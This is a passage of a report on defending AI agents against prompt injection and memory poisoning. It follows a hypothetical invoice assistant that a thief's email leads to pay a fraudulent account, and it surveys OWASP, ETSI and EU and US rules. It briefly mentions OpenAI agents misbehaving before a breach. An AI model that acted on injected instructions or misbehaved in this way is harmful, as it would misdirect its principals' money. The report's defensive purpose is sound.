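| Testing after release | Can attack the model and its classifiers | Can attack a copy of the whole assistant | Can attack its own service | Can only report failures |
| Memory inspection | Can do it where it also runs the memory | Can do it if it holds the memory or can export it; otherwise can only ask | Can label sources, keep snapshots and separate customers | Can delete entries if the product shows them; otherwise can only ask |
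| Tool restriction | Can only advise | Can choose the tools and set the limits | Can enforce limits inside its service | Can refuse an approval request |
| Monitoring | Can read activations and compare attacks across customers | Can log tool calls and memory use; can only ask for activation monitoring | Can log the calls it receives | Can only report odd results |

One company can fill several columns. When someone uses ChatGPT, OpenAI is the developer, the deployer and the memory provider.

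Activation monitoring is the clearest example of a defense that a company can't run itself if it rents its model. To do this monitoring, the invoice company could run an open model on its own machines, but it would then also have to replace the developer's classifiers and monitors.

Model updates, such as OpenAI's August change to GPT-5.6 Sol, are a second gap. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to notify deployers of security updates. For other model changes, it only recommends that developers help deployers, for instance with early access or numbered versions. If an update made the model more agreeable and, as a side effect, easier to fool with an email, the developer would probably not call it a security update. It could then meet all of the standard's mandatory requirements without warning the invoice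 company.

Memory providers tend to leave security to their customers. Zep, which sells agent memory, tells customers in its *Memory security best practices* to treat memory records as untrusted, restrict the agent's tools and require approval for important actions. This is reasonable, since Zep can't know whether a customer's agent pays invoices or recommends films. But a small company that buys a memory service may assume that the service also protects the memory.

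AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to divide memory by session, user and agent, and to share it only with explicit permission. One common mistake it lists is to check what arrives through the public entry point but save tool results and summaries to memory without checking them (AWS). The thief's email arrives as a tool result, so a company that made this mistake would not check it before it entered memory.

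The clerk may see only the assistant's replies, so she can report that a payment looks odd but can't find out which memory caused it.

### What the guidance asks for

The best-known list of agent risks is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) published in December 2025 with help from more than 100 contributors and which is still the current edition. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) matches most of the entries to a real incident. The invoice thief's email would fall under at least three entries, because it hijacks the agent's goal (ASI01), makes it misuse a legitimate tool (ASI02) and poisons its memory (ASI06). If the assistant's confident summary persuades a clerk to approve the new account, the attack also exploits human trust in agents (ASI09).

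The entry on memory has nine guidelines, which Will Velida, a software developer, goes through in *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*. They include scanning every new memory before saving it, separating users' sessions, recording sources, keeping sensitive data for less time and limiting who can access the stored memories. Another is to stop an agent's own output from automatically becoming trusted memory, which applies to the assistant's record of the March payment to the thief.

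The guidelines differ a lot in how much protection they offer. Karunanidhi's results suggest that scanning alone would let the thief's bank details through, whereas a payment rule can act on a record of where those details came from.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of the memory entry, describes the central problem as an agent carrying untrusted input forward. Its example is MemoryTrap, a flaw Cisco found in Claude Code that could turn a routine programming task into a lasting prompt injection.

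ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, is more useful for dividing the work because each requirement names the parties responsible. It builds on an earlier technical specification, TS 104 223. CADE explains that the new version has a stronger status because national standards bodies reviewed and approved it. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and calls deployers "system operators".

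| Measure | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Deployers test before launch, with the developer's support; both rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use | Both use independent testers; developers share their findings and retest after major updates |
| Memory inspection | Both check and clean data and inputs, and keep a tested recovery plan | Deployers can restore a known good state |
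| Tool restriction | Both give the system only the permissions it needs, after assessing the risk | Both build in ways for people to oversee the system |
| Monitoring | Deployers log system and user actions | Deployers analyse the logs; both monitor the model's internal states where that helps security |

The requirements in the memory row fit only loosely, because ETSI wrote them for data and AI systems in general. A company could have a good recovery plan for its servers but no clean copy of its assistant's memory.

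The monitoring row also sets a low bar. A company that records everything and never reads the logs meets the requirement.

ETSI requires developers to tell deployers about security threats they can't resolve, and deployers must tell their users. By the NCSC's analysis, prompt injection is one of these threats. The accounts clerk's employer should therefore tell her that an email can manipulate the assistant. This would cost almost nothing and might make her more careful with its summaries.

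Both parties must also publish a way to report vulnerabilities. More than a third of the AI vendors in Piao and colleagues' survey didn't have one.

The US standards agency, NIST, is at an earlier stage. According to the law firm Pillsbury, its AI Agent Standards Initiative covers how agents from different vendors work together and how to test their performance and security. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also asked for outside advice on securing agents. Pillsbury thinks this may lead to guidance that affects what large buyers demand of their suppliers.

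None of these documents binds the invoice company by itself. A customer, an insurer or a contract could still require it to follow one.

### What the law requires

Suppose the invoice company has an office in Dublin, so EU law applies to it. It also uses a model from a developer in California.

| Rules | Status | Whom they cover | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding | Providers and deployers of AI for listed uses, such as recruitment, and in regulated products | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for products |
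| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Binding | Developers that put such models on the EU market | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Model developers that sign | In use now |
| EU AI Act, transparency and AI literacy | Binding | Most businesses that offer or use AI, including ordinary deployers | In force, with a few later dates |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Developers of the largest models | Since January 1, 2026 |
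| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies | December 31, 2026, and January 31, 2027 |

The AI Act's strictest security duties, including its cybersecurity requirement, apply to high-risk systems. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties. The articles on monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents are in a different chapter, which is not in the new list of dates. But these articles also concern high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect until the rules defining those systems apply.

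The list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit checks and exam marking, but not paying suppliers. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises the Commission's draft guidelines, which classify a system by its purpose. Splitting the job among several agents or adding human approval doesn't change the classification. If the company started using its assistant to rank job applicants, the assistant would become high-risk even if a manager made every final decision.

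For now, the law requires much less of the company. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI and must disclose deepfakes. A business that puts its own brand on a chatbot also counts as a provider and has to tell people they are talking to a machine. These duties wouldn't have stopped the thief, and the Act wouldn't require the company to report the £4,800 payment. But if the assistant leaked personal data, data protection law might require a report to the regulator within 72 hours.

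Since 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. They must report relevant information "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds deadlines. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* lists five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

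OpenAI reported the July breach of Hugging Face to the AI Office, but the incident showed how uncertain the reporting duty is. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law covered that incident but may not cover future ones. TNW notes that the Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and that OpenAI mainly blamed a research model it had never released. TNW also found no clear deadline for reporting cases where a model behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no measurable harm. Early reports would be most useful in those cases, since OpenAI staff had seen its agents misbehaving weeks before the breach.

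The Code also requires developers to assign responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. Developers must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Ordinary deployers don't have to do this, though the invoice company would benefit from naming one person who owns the assistant's risks.

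California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. As passed in 2025, it requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework. The law defines critical safety incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the breach probably fell below the reporting thresholds of this law and of similar ones in Illinois and New York. A hijacked invoice assistant would fall far below the threshold. Even for a reportable incident, developers have to submit little more than a summary.

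### The White House commitments

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The White House now lists SpaceX instead of xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee oversees the whole process.

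The deadlines came later, at a December meeting. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31. They are also to announce a process by that date for controls that stop models from getting into systems unexpectedly. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies made a weaker promise about the board committee, saying they "will aim" to have it review their compliance by the same date.

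The accord isn't legally enforceable, although President Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass an audit after very different tests.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the signing but didn't sign. Both companies sell agents to businesses, and Microsoft's Payables Agent is the real product closest to the invoice assistant. The accord covers frontier model developers, so even the signatories promised nothing about how their customers set up payment tools or memory.

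### What a small company can do

There is little evidence on cost. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, the European Commission estimated a cost of €23,850 to €40,400 for each high-risk system of certain kinds. A bank with fifty such systems would pay about €1.2 million to €2 million, which it can afford more easily than a twenty-person firm can afford €30,000 for one. The EU has extended some relief to medium-sized firms. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines for companies with fewer than 750 employees that also meet a limit on turnover or assets.

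Those figures are for legal compliance, which the invoice assistant mostly doesn't need. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for securing an ordinary agent, or for the staff it takes. As a rough estimate, if the company checks eight false alerts a month at ten minutes each, phones three suppliers at twenty minutes each, and spends five minutes every working day on the list of memory changes, that would take about four hours a month. Running and reading a monthly test would take another four, for a total of one working day a month plus the initial setup.

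Velida's account shows which protections a lone developer adds first. His agent answers questions about his own health data. He had already separated conversations from one another, given the agent access to a single database, and set it to save its own replies but not raw tool results. He hadn't yet added scanning, an expiry date for old conversations, or alerts for unusual activity. The protections he had were mostly one-time design choices, whereas alerts need someone to keep reading them.

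A small company would also do well to start with an approved list of accounts and a payment cap that ordinary software enforces. It can then add free tools. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes an open-source program that checks everything an agent reads from or writes to memory and detects changes to entries that should never change. The company could include its approved account numbers in those entries. Like other scanners, the program will probably miss plain false statements.

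A large company can also pay independent testers, keep staff on call at weekends, and run its own models with activation monitoring. It has more bargaining power too, so it can refuse to sign unless it gets notice of every model change, the developer's test results, a full export of memory with sources, and help during an incident. The invoice company will usually have to accept the standard contract, but before signing it can check whether the developer offers fixed model versions and whether the memory provider lets customers download and restore their data. If the provider doesn't, the company can keep its supplier records in an ordinary database that the assistant can read but not change.
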